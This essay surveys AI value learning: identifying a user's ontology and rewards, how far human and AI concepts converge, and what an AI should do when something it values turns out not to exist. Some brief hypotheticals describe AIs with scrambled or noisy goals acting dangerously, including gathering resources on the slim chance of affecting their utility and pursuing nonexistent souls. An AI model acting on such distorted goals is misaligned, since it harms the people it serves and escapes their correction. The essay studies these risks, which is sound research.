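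The difference can still affect what the owner should do, even though no record of the pond could show which action is right. Suppose a healthy pond is worth 1, a sick one is worth 0, and aerating a healthy pond keeps it healthy but subtracts 0.3, leaving 0.7. In the two-state model, leaving the pond alone is worth 0.8. In the three-state model, it is worth 0.64 + 0.32v, where v is the value of a middling pond. If v is 0.5, this is also 0.8, and the owner should leave the pond alone. If the owner considers a middling pond no better than a sick one, v is 0, so leaving the pond alone is worth only 0.64 and they should aerate.

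### Models without hidden states

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes models that have no hidden states. It starts from an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test. A test is a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow, and each entry is the probability of getting those observations if those actions are taken after that history. The table's rank, which the paper calls the system's linear dimension, is the number of columns needed to calculate all the others as weighted sums. A predictive state representation keeps only the probabilities of the tests in those columns, called "core tests", and updates them after each observation.

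Both pond models need just two core tests, a clear surface tomorrow and a green one. The chance of two clear days, for example, is

0.832 × P(clear tomorrow) − 0.288 × P(green tomorrow)

which gives 0.608 for a healthy pond and 0.16 for a sick one. A POMDP with k states never has a linear dimension above k, but it can have a lower one, as the three-state pond does. Some systems have a linear dimension of 3 and yet no POMDP with finitely many states can model them. Predictive state representations can handle these systems because their weights can be negative, unlike the probabilities in a POMDP.

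Someone who could predict the pond perfectly would therefore know its linear dimension but not its hidden states, and there might be no finite list of states to find. According to *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), anyone who knows the expected outcome of every possible test knows everything about the system's state. This definition of state works well for prediction, but it leaves out anything the owner values beyond test outcomes. Kosoy's instrumental rewards stay within this limit, and have to value a middling pond at exactly 0.5. The argument for accepting the limit is her example of a goal that no agent could learn.

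### Values or mistakes?

The owner's behaviour could provide evidence that the pond can't, but it depends on the owner's mistakes as well as their values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any values.

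If the owner skims the pond every day, they may want a clear surface and know how to get one. They may instead want a healthy pond and wrongly believe that skimming helps, or even want a green surface and always choose the worst way to get it. Watching the owner in more situations wouldn't show which explanation is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

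Preferring simple explanations of behaviour doesn't reliably identify a person's values either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, the simplest explanations include absurd ones. In one, the person wants nothing and their planner outputs their actual behaviour regardless of the reward. In another, they get a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do. A realistic explanation has to specify the person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to take a longer program, but they argue for it only informally. They prove that reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little length, so a preference for short programs can't distinguish someone's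 values from the exact opposite.

Answering a question is also behaviour. If the owner says that toxin would worry them, they may care about toxin, or they may be wrong about themselves. Still, people read each other's wishes fairly well and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

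The measure of goal-directedness in Kosoy's superimitation protocol contains assumptions of this kind, including that people are good at achieving their goals. That assumption rules out the reversed explanation, but it would also produce wrong results for someone who is reliably bad at getting what they want.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

An AI doesn't always need to know the exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) represents a source of data as a function f of the true reward function R*, and what the AI needs to compute as another function g. The data are sufficient for computing g(R*) if every reward function R with f(R) = f(R*) also has g(R) = g(R*).

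Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to the usual models of human behaviour. In the Boltzmann-rational model, people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. If someone really behaves this way, their policy determines their reward function except for two kinds of change:

- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state.
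- Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

Neither changes the ranking of policies, so this ambiguity is harmless in the same environment. If the person always acts optimally, their behaviour reveals the best policies but usually not how the other policies rank.

The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose a healthy pond left untreated stays healthy 80% of the time, and the owner's reward is 1 if it stays healthy and 0 if it falls sick. The expected reward is 0.8. A reward function that assigns 0.75 to staying healthy and 1 to falling sick has the same expected value, so it would lead to the same behaviour. But suppose the AI can now divert a stream so that an untreated pond is certain to fall sick. The true reward function assigns this outcome 0, while the other assigns it 1, which is more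 than the 0.75 it assigns to a pond that is certain to stay healthy.

Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1 and prove that it can reach 1 if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, or if the discount factor changes at all. This is a worst case over reward functions that can depend on the whole step. If the reward could depend only on the resulting state, as in Kosoy's POMDPs, a healthy pond would also have to be worth 0.75 after aeration, and the error would show in the owner's choices between aerating and leaving the pond alone. But this restriction assumes that people value only the resulting state.

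If an AI is wrong about the transition probabilities a person plans with, the reward function it infers isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies in any environment. This could happen with an owner who skims because they think it cures ponds. The AI therefore has to learn how the owner thinks ponds change before it can trust what their behaviour seems to show about their values. If the AI needs the full ranking of policies, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only one kind of error, a wrong estimate of how noisy someone's choices are. Skalse writes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that any method of learning rewards relies on assumptions about ethics and human psychology, and that researchers shouldn't expect to get those assumptions exactly right.

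### What could narrow the gap

A prior that favours simple ontologies would give the two-state pond a higher probability than the three-state one. Such a prior works if people's concepts have short descriptions in the language the designer uses to measure length. Suppose an ontology that includes toxin takes 20 more bits to describe than one without it, and the prior halves the probability for each bit. The longer ontology starts out about a million times less probable. In the earlier example, an owner with this ontology was 4.5 times as likely as an owner with the shorter one to say they would worry about a pond that looked and smelled fine. It would take ten independent answers like that to make the longer ontology more probable, but an owner's answers to similar questions are hardly independent.

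Questions about hypothetical cases reveal more when the right choice isn't obvious. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies someone choosing between two actions, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If c is the loss from treating unnecessarily and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a heart attack, the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who always knows the diagnosis reveals nothing about c. But an owner who treats ponds with a 30% chance of being sick and leaves those with a 20% chance untreated must have a c between 0.2 and 0.3.

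This method assumes that the AI knows what probabilities the owner's evidence supports. Laidlaw and Russell allow for some mistakes, such as ignoring part of the evidence, but only if they take a limited form. Suppose the owner starts treating when the evidence indicates a 30% chance of sickness by the AI's estimate but 60% by the owner's. The AI will conclude that the owner minds an unnecessary treatment less than half as much as a missed illness, when they actually mind it one and a half times as much. Asking questions also has a weakness that observing choices lacks, because people may judge a described case differently from one they experience.

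Experiments on the pond can separate two models only if some action makes their predictions differ. The predictions of the two-state and three-state models could match under every action if a middling pond always responded like an equal mixture of the other two. Observing the owner in varied environments removes much of the ambiguity about their rewards if they plan equally well in all of them. If they don't, the AI may mistake a new planning error for a new value. Experiments can also change the owner's ontology, as taking part in a study of toxic algae probably would.

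Dialogic RL tries to build a shared language, which requires words to mean the same thing to both parties even in cases they haven't discussed. If one pond in a thousand is toxic, a hundred random examples have about a 90% chance of including no toxic ponds. The owner and the AI could then agree on whether each example is "healthy" and still mean different things by the word.

Finally, developers can look inside the AI. This could show whether it uses two states or three, which its predictions would never reveal, but developers would still have to work out what the states refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures in two models aren't enough to establish what either represents. An internal state that is active for every healthy pond the developers have tested might represent "healthy" or "healthy or toxic". Developers can't inspect the owner's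 mind in the same way, and even with a complete description of the owner's brain, they would have to make some assumption about which parts count as goals.

### Do people and AI systems share concepts?

These methods would all work better if people and AI systems already divided up the world in similar ways. The evidence that they do is strongest for everyday objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues of 4.7 million judgements, made by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, about which of several objects was the odd one out. The study covered 1,854 objects, and the researchers summarised each group's judgements with 66 dimensions. The AI systems' dimensions, such as "animal-related", were easy to interpret and strongly resembled the human ones. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*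 (2025) used concepts from Llama 3 70B to predict human odd-one-out judgements. The predictions fell short of the limit set by people's agreement with each other, about 68%, and diverged from human judgements on visual dimensions.

Those systems are several generations old. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that models will represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. They found that larger models can look more similar by chance, and corrected for this by shuffling which image went with which text. The correction reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and one common measure of overall similarity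 from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both models, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between models extends beyond near neighbours. The study linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network, and the networks of larger models also had more links in common. But the models agreed much less about distances. The score for neighbours fell to 39% of its original value when a 10% difference in the length of a shared link reduced the link's weight by about 60%, and to 6% when a 1% difference had the same effect.

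Agreement about which items are close together may be enough to learn a word from examples, but it helps Lang and Forré's approach less, because that approach needs a linear translation between features. These studies also compare AI models with each other, on images and text, while an ontology includes how the world responds to actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* describes convergence on this as largely unexplored.

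Results for moral concepts are mixed. Several studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs of opposites, such as care and harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used short scenarios to find a direction in each model's activations for each foundation, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. The models distinguished the foundations in ways that matched human judgements, even before they were trained to follow instructions. Pushing activations along a direction also changed the models' moral judgements predictably, which suggests the models use these directions.

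Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, found a much weaker match in 23 models with up to 235 billion parameters. They derived 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions from an existing collection and compared some of them with the models' activations. For each concept, they averaged the activations for its most typical examples. A negative similarity between two opposites means that the model represents them as pointing in opposing directions:

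| Pair | Average similarity | Models with a positive similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

The models were also poor at representing degree, such as how much more typical a harm killing is than slapping. The correlation with human ratings averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. Linear probes, which estimate a quantity directly from activations, recovered at most 26% of the variation in the full set of ratings.

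The two studies are compatible, because Yu and colleagues mainly tested whether models can distinguish care from authority, while Li and colleagues tested whether they can distinguish care from harm. A model could represent the topic of a moral question much better than it represents how people would answer it. A positive similarity between care and harm may also be less alarming than it looks, since feeding a child and hitting a child have a lot in common apart from their moral value.

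Li and colleagues also trained four models to give the answers people preferred. The models' accuracy on moral judgements rose to between 0.69 and 0.78, but the match between their internal similarities and the human ones barely changed from about 0.05. Directly training the internal similarities raised the match to between 0.24 and 0.28 but improved the answers little. An AI can therefore learn to answer moral questions as people do without organising the underlying concepts the way people do.

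Other studies compare models' moral judgements with people's. Russo (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found that on 1,618 real dilemmas, models reproduced human judgements only when people largely agreed, and relied on a narrower range of values than people did. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Each company's larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. This is evidence against the hope that AI systems will acquire human values just by becoming more capable. It is weaker evidence about the models' concepts, because an AI that learns its user's values has to represent care and authority but doesn't have to start out weighing them as the user does.

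### How much each approach needs to know

Kosoy's prior over ontologies can tolerate a good deal of ambiguity, because subjective regret doesn't penalise an AI for failing to learn what the user doesn't know either. It can't tolerate a set of candidates that leaves out the user's ontology and everything close to it. The other approaches have different requirements:

| Approach | What someone has to identify | A result that would count against it |
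|---|---|---|
| Instrumental rewards | How the world responds to every course of action, but no hidden states | People consistently assign different values to situations that they agree no test could distinguish |
| Prior over ontologies | Enough of the user's ontology to choose between plans | Two AIs with different reasonable priors question the same user at length and still choose different plans |
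| De Blanc's translation | The map between two known models, from their structure alone | People who understand both models agree on a map, and the method often finds a different one |
| One fixed ontology | The user's whole ontology, and how each hypothesis fits into it | Users who learn of a new distinction often give the new case a value that no old state had |
| Natural latents | Only the variables the user values | For most of these variables, no two separate sets of observations are each enough to determine the value |
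| Belief models | The value of each trajectory, given what the user believes | Linear functions of an AI's activations predict people's judgements much worse than other people do |
| Computational Superimitation | The program that the user is, and its goal | In simulated agents with known goals and biases, the measure of goal-directedness picks the wrong goals |

Li and colleagues' probes come close to the test for belief models. The probes' low scores suggest that the networks don't contain people's moral judgements in a form that a linear translation could use. But each judgement came from a single annotator, and another person might have predicted it poorly too. Researchers could check this by asking several people to judge each action and comparing the probes' errors with how much the people disagree.

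## What to do when a valued thing turns out not to exist

An AI could learn its user's ontology perfectly and then discover that something in it isn't real. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It first encourages compassion and churchgoing, but then works out how human consciousness arises and finds that there are no souls.

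Some concepts, such as ghosts and immortal souls, have no counterpart in physics, but most can be revised to fit a new theory. Someone who defines diamond by the bonds between carbon atoms needs to change the definition only slightly after learning about nuclei and isotopes. Someone who defines temperature by the motion of atoms has to change more, because in quantum physics atoms keep some motion even at absolute zero. Physicists now define temperature by how a system's entropy changes with its energy, which gives nearly the same numbers in ordinary conditions.

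The size of a change to an agent's model of the world does not reliably predict how much it disrupts the agent's goals. Replacing everyday objects with particles changes almost the whole model, but friends and tables still exist as arrangements of particles. Removing a ghost changes only one item, yet nothing in the new model corresponds to what the person who valued the ghost cared about.

### Diamonds in an unfamiliar universe

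Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, from a website on AI alignment that Yudkowsky started, asks how to program an agent to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal is deliberately simple and the agent has unlimited computing power, but two difficulties remain:

- Unknown substrate: the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus has six protons and protons consist of quarks, but something else may underlie quarks.
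- Unknown representation: even programmers who know exactly what diamonds are may not know how to find them in the agent's model.

The problem of unknown representation is extreme for AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that predict its inputs, and there is no general rule for extracting an amount of diamond from a program. For example, a program might simulate a universe in which a superintelligence evolves and makes the predictions. Any concept of diamond would then be somewhere in the superintelligence's thoughts.

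Programmers could instead restrict the hypotheses the agent considers. Arbital's "AIXI-atomic" considers only universes made of classical atoms, as a physicist in 1900 might have described them. Carbon atoms are objects of type 6, and the utility function counts those bonded to exactly four others of type 6. This works in every universe the agent can consider, but those don't include ours. When AIXI-atomic sees evidence of quantum effects, its simplest explanation is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what its camera shows. It then tries to maximise the diamond outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what this would lead it to do in our universe.

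Adding quantum universes to the hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function gives them all the same value c. If p is the probability that atoms are classical, and the agent can't change p, a plan's expected value is

(1 − p)c + p × (expected diamond if atoms are classical)

The term (1 − p)c is the same for every plan, so the agent ranks plans by the other term alone, even if p is one in a billion. In effect, it cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

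The programmers would want the agent to start counting nuclei with six protons, a step that Arbital calls utility rebinding. Arbital suggests writing the hypotheses in a language that lets a program search them for, say, things that bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The program could repeat the search whenever the model changed.

Even this repair involves a choice about values, such as whether to count carbon-14. It forms the same bonds as carbon-12, the most common isotope, but has two more neutrons. The choice hardly matters for ordinary diamonds. About 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, so a rule that counted only carbon-12 atoms bonded to four other carbon-12 atoms would still count about 95% of the atoms. But that rule would give no value to a diamond of pure carbon-14, while a looser one would give it full value. Arbital compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees,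 which have some but not all of the mental abilities that make up a person.

One commenter thought the problem was an artefact of the example, because nobody would write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter argued that an AI would learn from its perceptions what words refer to, and that the same learning would update the references when its model of physics changed. This is a good answer for diamonds but less helpful for souls, since people use the word fluently even though souls don't exist.

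### Too many counterparts

A concept can also have several possible successors. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes a programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms, builds an AI to care only about people who exist now, and then dies. Humans later settle other galaxies, and the AI has to apply its rule in a relativistic universe, where observers moving differently disagree about which distant events are happening now.

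If the AI uses its own frame of reference to define "now", distant people can repeatedly start and stop mattering as the Earth turns. For an AI on the equator and a galaxy 2.5 million light years away in the equatorial plane, the Earth's rotation shifts which moment in that galaxy counts as "now" by almost eight years in twelve hours. The AI could instead adopt a standard frame of reference, or count only people whose births could already have affected it. It could also abandon the rule and guess what the programmer would have chosen. The post describes all these options as somewhat counter-intuitive.

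### When the translation fails

In 2011, Stuart Armstrong classified what might happen to an AI whose goal doesn't survive a change of ontology. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis, reproduces his ratings:

| What happens | Armstrong's comment | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't understand the world | Very unlikely | None |
| Its utility function is scrambled, and it can't affect the result | Likelihood uncertain | Low |
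| Its utility function is scrambled, but it can affect the result | People may notice the change | Very high |
| Its utility function gains a lot of noise | Hard to notice | Maximal |
| Its utility function gains a little noise | Small chance of a tolerable outcome; some precautions may still work | High |

Armstrong considers a noisy version of the old goal more dangerous than a completely alien one because people are less likely to notice it. This is a reason to distrust translations that look roughly right. But the rating of "low" seems too optimistic. Like the diamond agent, an AI that is almost certain it can't affect its utility still has reason to act on the remaining chance that it can, and might gather resources to do so.

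### How people cope

*Ontological crisis in humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can't take the new model's states as input. People's values also seem to refer to everyday things, such as themselves, other people and inanimate matter, yet learning physics doesn't make people crash. Dai thinks this is because they never translate their values into the terms of physics. Like an agent with Kosoy's fixed ontology, they keep their old concepts and add physics where they need it, so they don't have to decide which patterns of particles are pain.

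Dai doubts that this would still work in a future where people could have countless copies or merge into group minds. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues, more optimistically, that people survive such crises because their values are imprecise, though it concedes that a few people respond to a very large change by killing themselves or joining a cult.

Losing faith in God is a common example of an ontological crisis, but Dai considers it mild at most, because removing gods from the model leaves everything else in place. One commenter disagreed, arguing that someone who derives every obligation from God's will would go from one moral axiom to none. Dai replied that he doubted anyone's values really worked that way, whatever they professed. Another commenter thought it far harder to cope with learning that something isn't real than with learning that it merely isn't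 fundamental. That seems right, and it means that how easily people accept that objects are made of atoms tells us little about how an AI should handle values that refer to souls.

### Letting the value lapse

Suppose the pond's owner values both the pond's health and the contentment of a spirit that the owner believes lives in the water. The owner keeps the water quiet and leaves flowers on the bank, but the spirit does not exist.

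The AI could treat all outcomes as equally good for the spirit and look after only the pond's health. This is safe enough for an owner who has other values. If the spirit has a one-in-a-million chance of existing and its contentment would matter as much as the pond's health, the AI will sacrifice at most about a millionth of the value of the pond's health for it. Tegmark's AI has no other goal, so it would keep working for souls unless the probability that they exist was exactly zero.

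If every value lapsed because its object didn't exist, nothing would matter. Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, links the modern form of the fear that nothing matters to the rise of natural science and the decline of religion. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that science can show that heat consists of moving particles, but not that only fundamental things are worth valuing. That argument supports valuing heat, which exists, but not a spirit that doesn't.

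An agent can also keep valuing something after learning that it doesn't exist. A child who finds that nobody baked the promised cake still wants cake, and might bake one. An AI that reasoned this way might try to create what was missing. In an example from Arbital, aliens feel that they should obey an all-knowing Hive Queen. If they learned that she wasn't all-knowing, they might try to build a queen who knew as much as possible. An AI could similarly install a machine that behaved like a contented spirit, which the owner might find comforting or grotesque.

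### The nearest thing, or the reason behind it

Transferring the value to the nearest counterpart works for carbon but can go badly wrong in other cases. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had learned to value caloric might look for the most similar thing in modern physics, perhaps electricity, and lose the warmth they liked. De Blanc's method is prone to this mistake because it translates every new state into some mixture of old ones, however poor the fit. A designer could at least treat a high remaining divergence as a warning.

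Arbital favors going back to the feeling that came before the mistaken theory. A person who valued caloric would value warmth again. A person who had equated goodness with God's commands would return to the moral feelings behind that belief, instead of looking for the most godlike thing that exists.

Pärnpuu describes an AI built in the Middle Ages to end disease by killing witches. It measures its success by the amount of disease, so it could eventually discover that killing witches doesn't help. It would still have its true purpose, but only because its builders recorded that purpose separately. Nobody has recorded the true purpose of the pond's owner, which may be quiet, respect for the water, or a link with their family's past.

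It is also unclear how far back the AI should trace a value. Tegmark points out that people's desires evolved because they helped spread genes, but people use contraception because they are loyal to their desires rather than to their genes' success. So the AI should stop at a purpose the person cares about. It could also go too far back in a person's moral history. Arbital notes that the belief that God created all souls equal helped produce opposition to slavery. If the AI returned to raw feelings, it might discard the conviction that everyone has rights as well as the theology.

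### Asking the user

An AI that can't find a good counterpart for something it values could report an error and ask for guidance, as Wentworth hopes a method for matching models would do. Arbital recommends asking about ambiguities, but warns that the AI must still be able to identify the people it should ask. If it defines programmers as things made of fundamental carbon atoms, it would no longer recognize any programmers after learning that carbon atoms aren't fundamental.

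The question itself may be harmful. Elliott and Isserow argue in *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)* that, given plausible assumptions about what people want, an ordinary person probably shouldn't choose to learn the truth about moral nihilism. Telling the pond's owner that there is no spirit could likewise leave them worse off by their own standards. The AI could instead ask whether they would still want the flowers if there were no spirit. This reveals less, but it might still make the owner suspicious, and they may mispredict their own reaction.

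### Revising concepts as people would endorse

Demski, who wants the AI to follow people's own views on how to revise their concepts, considers someone who justifies almost everything they value by saying that it makes their ancestors happy, and who believes that the ancestors are still around to be happy. On learning otherwise, this person might:

- give up the values that depended on the ancestors;
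- keep the same values without that justification;
- keep a more abstract idea of making ancestors happy;
- keep most of the values but correct those that the belief had distorted.

Demski's AI would try to find which of these responses each person would accept after reflection. This is the most attractive answer, because the others go wrong mainly when they ignore what the person would want. But it relies on reflection having a reasonably definite result. Arbital points out that someone who has stopped valuing warmth and someone who values moving particles can both be consistent, so a wish for consistency doesn't determine which to become.

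Dai goes further and suggests that there may be no principled way to translate human values at all. A commenter replied that the problem instead seemed to have too many solutions. Either way, the AI would need some further basis for choosing. Arbital considers letting one person review the results of different methods and reject any that horrify them. As a counterexample, it says that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later people would care about a glorious death in battle.

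### What philosophers can contribute

Pärnpuu uses the philosophy of science to separate easy cases from hard ones. In the easiest, "bridge laws" connect the old terms to the new, as in Ernest Nagel's account of how one theory reduces to another. The molecular theory of heat is an example. Pain is harder because different physical states can produce it in different people and animals, so no single law will identify it. In the hardest cases, as Paul Feyerabend argued, a new theory completely replaces the old one's ontology. The word "mass", for example, means different things in relativity and Newtonian mechanics. Pärnpuu concludes that an AI would have to understand both theories in such cases, because neither logic nor more data would connect them.

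Philosophers of language disagree about when a word fails to refer to anything. On a descriptive theory, a word refers to whatever fits enough of the beliefs people associate with it, so "witch" refers to nobody. On a causal theory, a word refers to whatever people were in contact with when they began to use it, so "witch" might refer to the women who were accused. The history of science doesn't settle which theory is right, since chemists kept the word "atom" after learning that atoms can be split but gave up "phlogiston", a substance that burning things were supposed to release.

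These theories can help predict whether people will keep using a word, but they don't determine what to value. Someone who feared witches has no reason to fear the accused women, even if the causal theory is correct. Philosophy therefore gives some support to Demski's view that the person's own judgement is needed, but little to a general rule for finding counterparts.

### What a prior over ontologies adds

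A prior over ontologies can include several readings of an ambiguous concept. Suppose an AI assigns 80% probability to its user's idea of diamond including every isotope of carbon and 20% to it including only carbon-12. A carbon-14 diamond then has 0.8 times the expected value of a carbon-12 one, so the AI should use carbon-12 if it costs about the same. Arbital recommends that the AI ask rather than optimise a mixture of readings, especially when the readings call for different strategies. Kosoy's AI can also ask, so the two approaches differ mainly when the AI can't get an answer.

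The method fails if none of the readings is right. Suppose the AI thinks the owner's concern for the spirit is really about either quiet water or the custom of leaving flowers, with equal probability, but the owner actually wants the pond never to leave the family. The owner says they wouldn't mind a noisy pump, an answer with a probability of 0.1 under the first reading and 0.6 under the second. They also say they wouldn't mind if the flowers stopped, an answer with a probability of 0.6 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Each reading gives this pair of answers a probability of only 0.06, but Bayes' rule compares the readings only with each other, so the AI still thinks each is 50% likely.

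A designer could add a third hypothesis, "something else", which gives every answer a probability of 0.5. If it starts at 10% and the other two at 45% each, the same answers raise it to about 32%. Two more answers that fit the other hypotheses just as badly would raise it to about 66%. The AI would then have good evidence that it has misunderstood the owner, but "something else" has no reward function, so the AI can't use it to compare plans. It could fall back on a safe baseline, as Kosoy proposes for an AI that predicts its user's answers poorly, but it would still need to find the interpretation it is missing.
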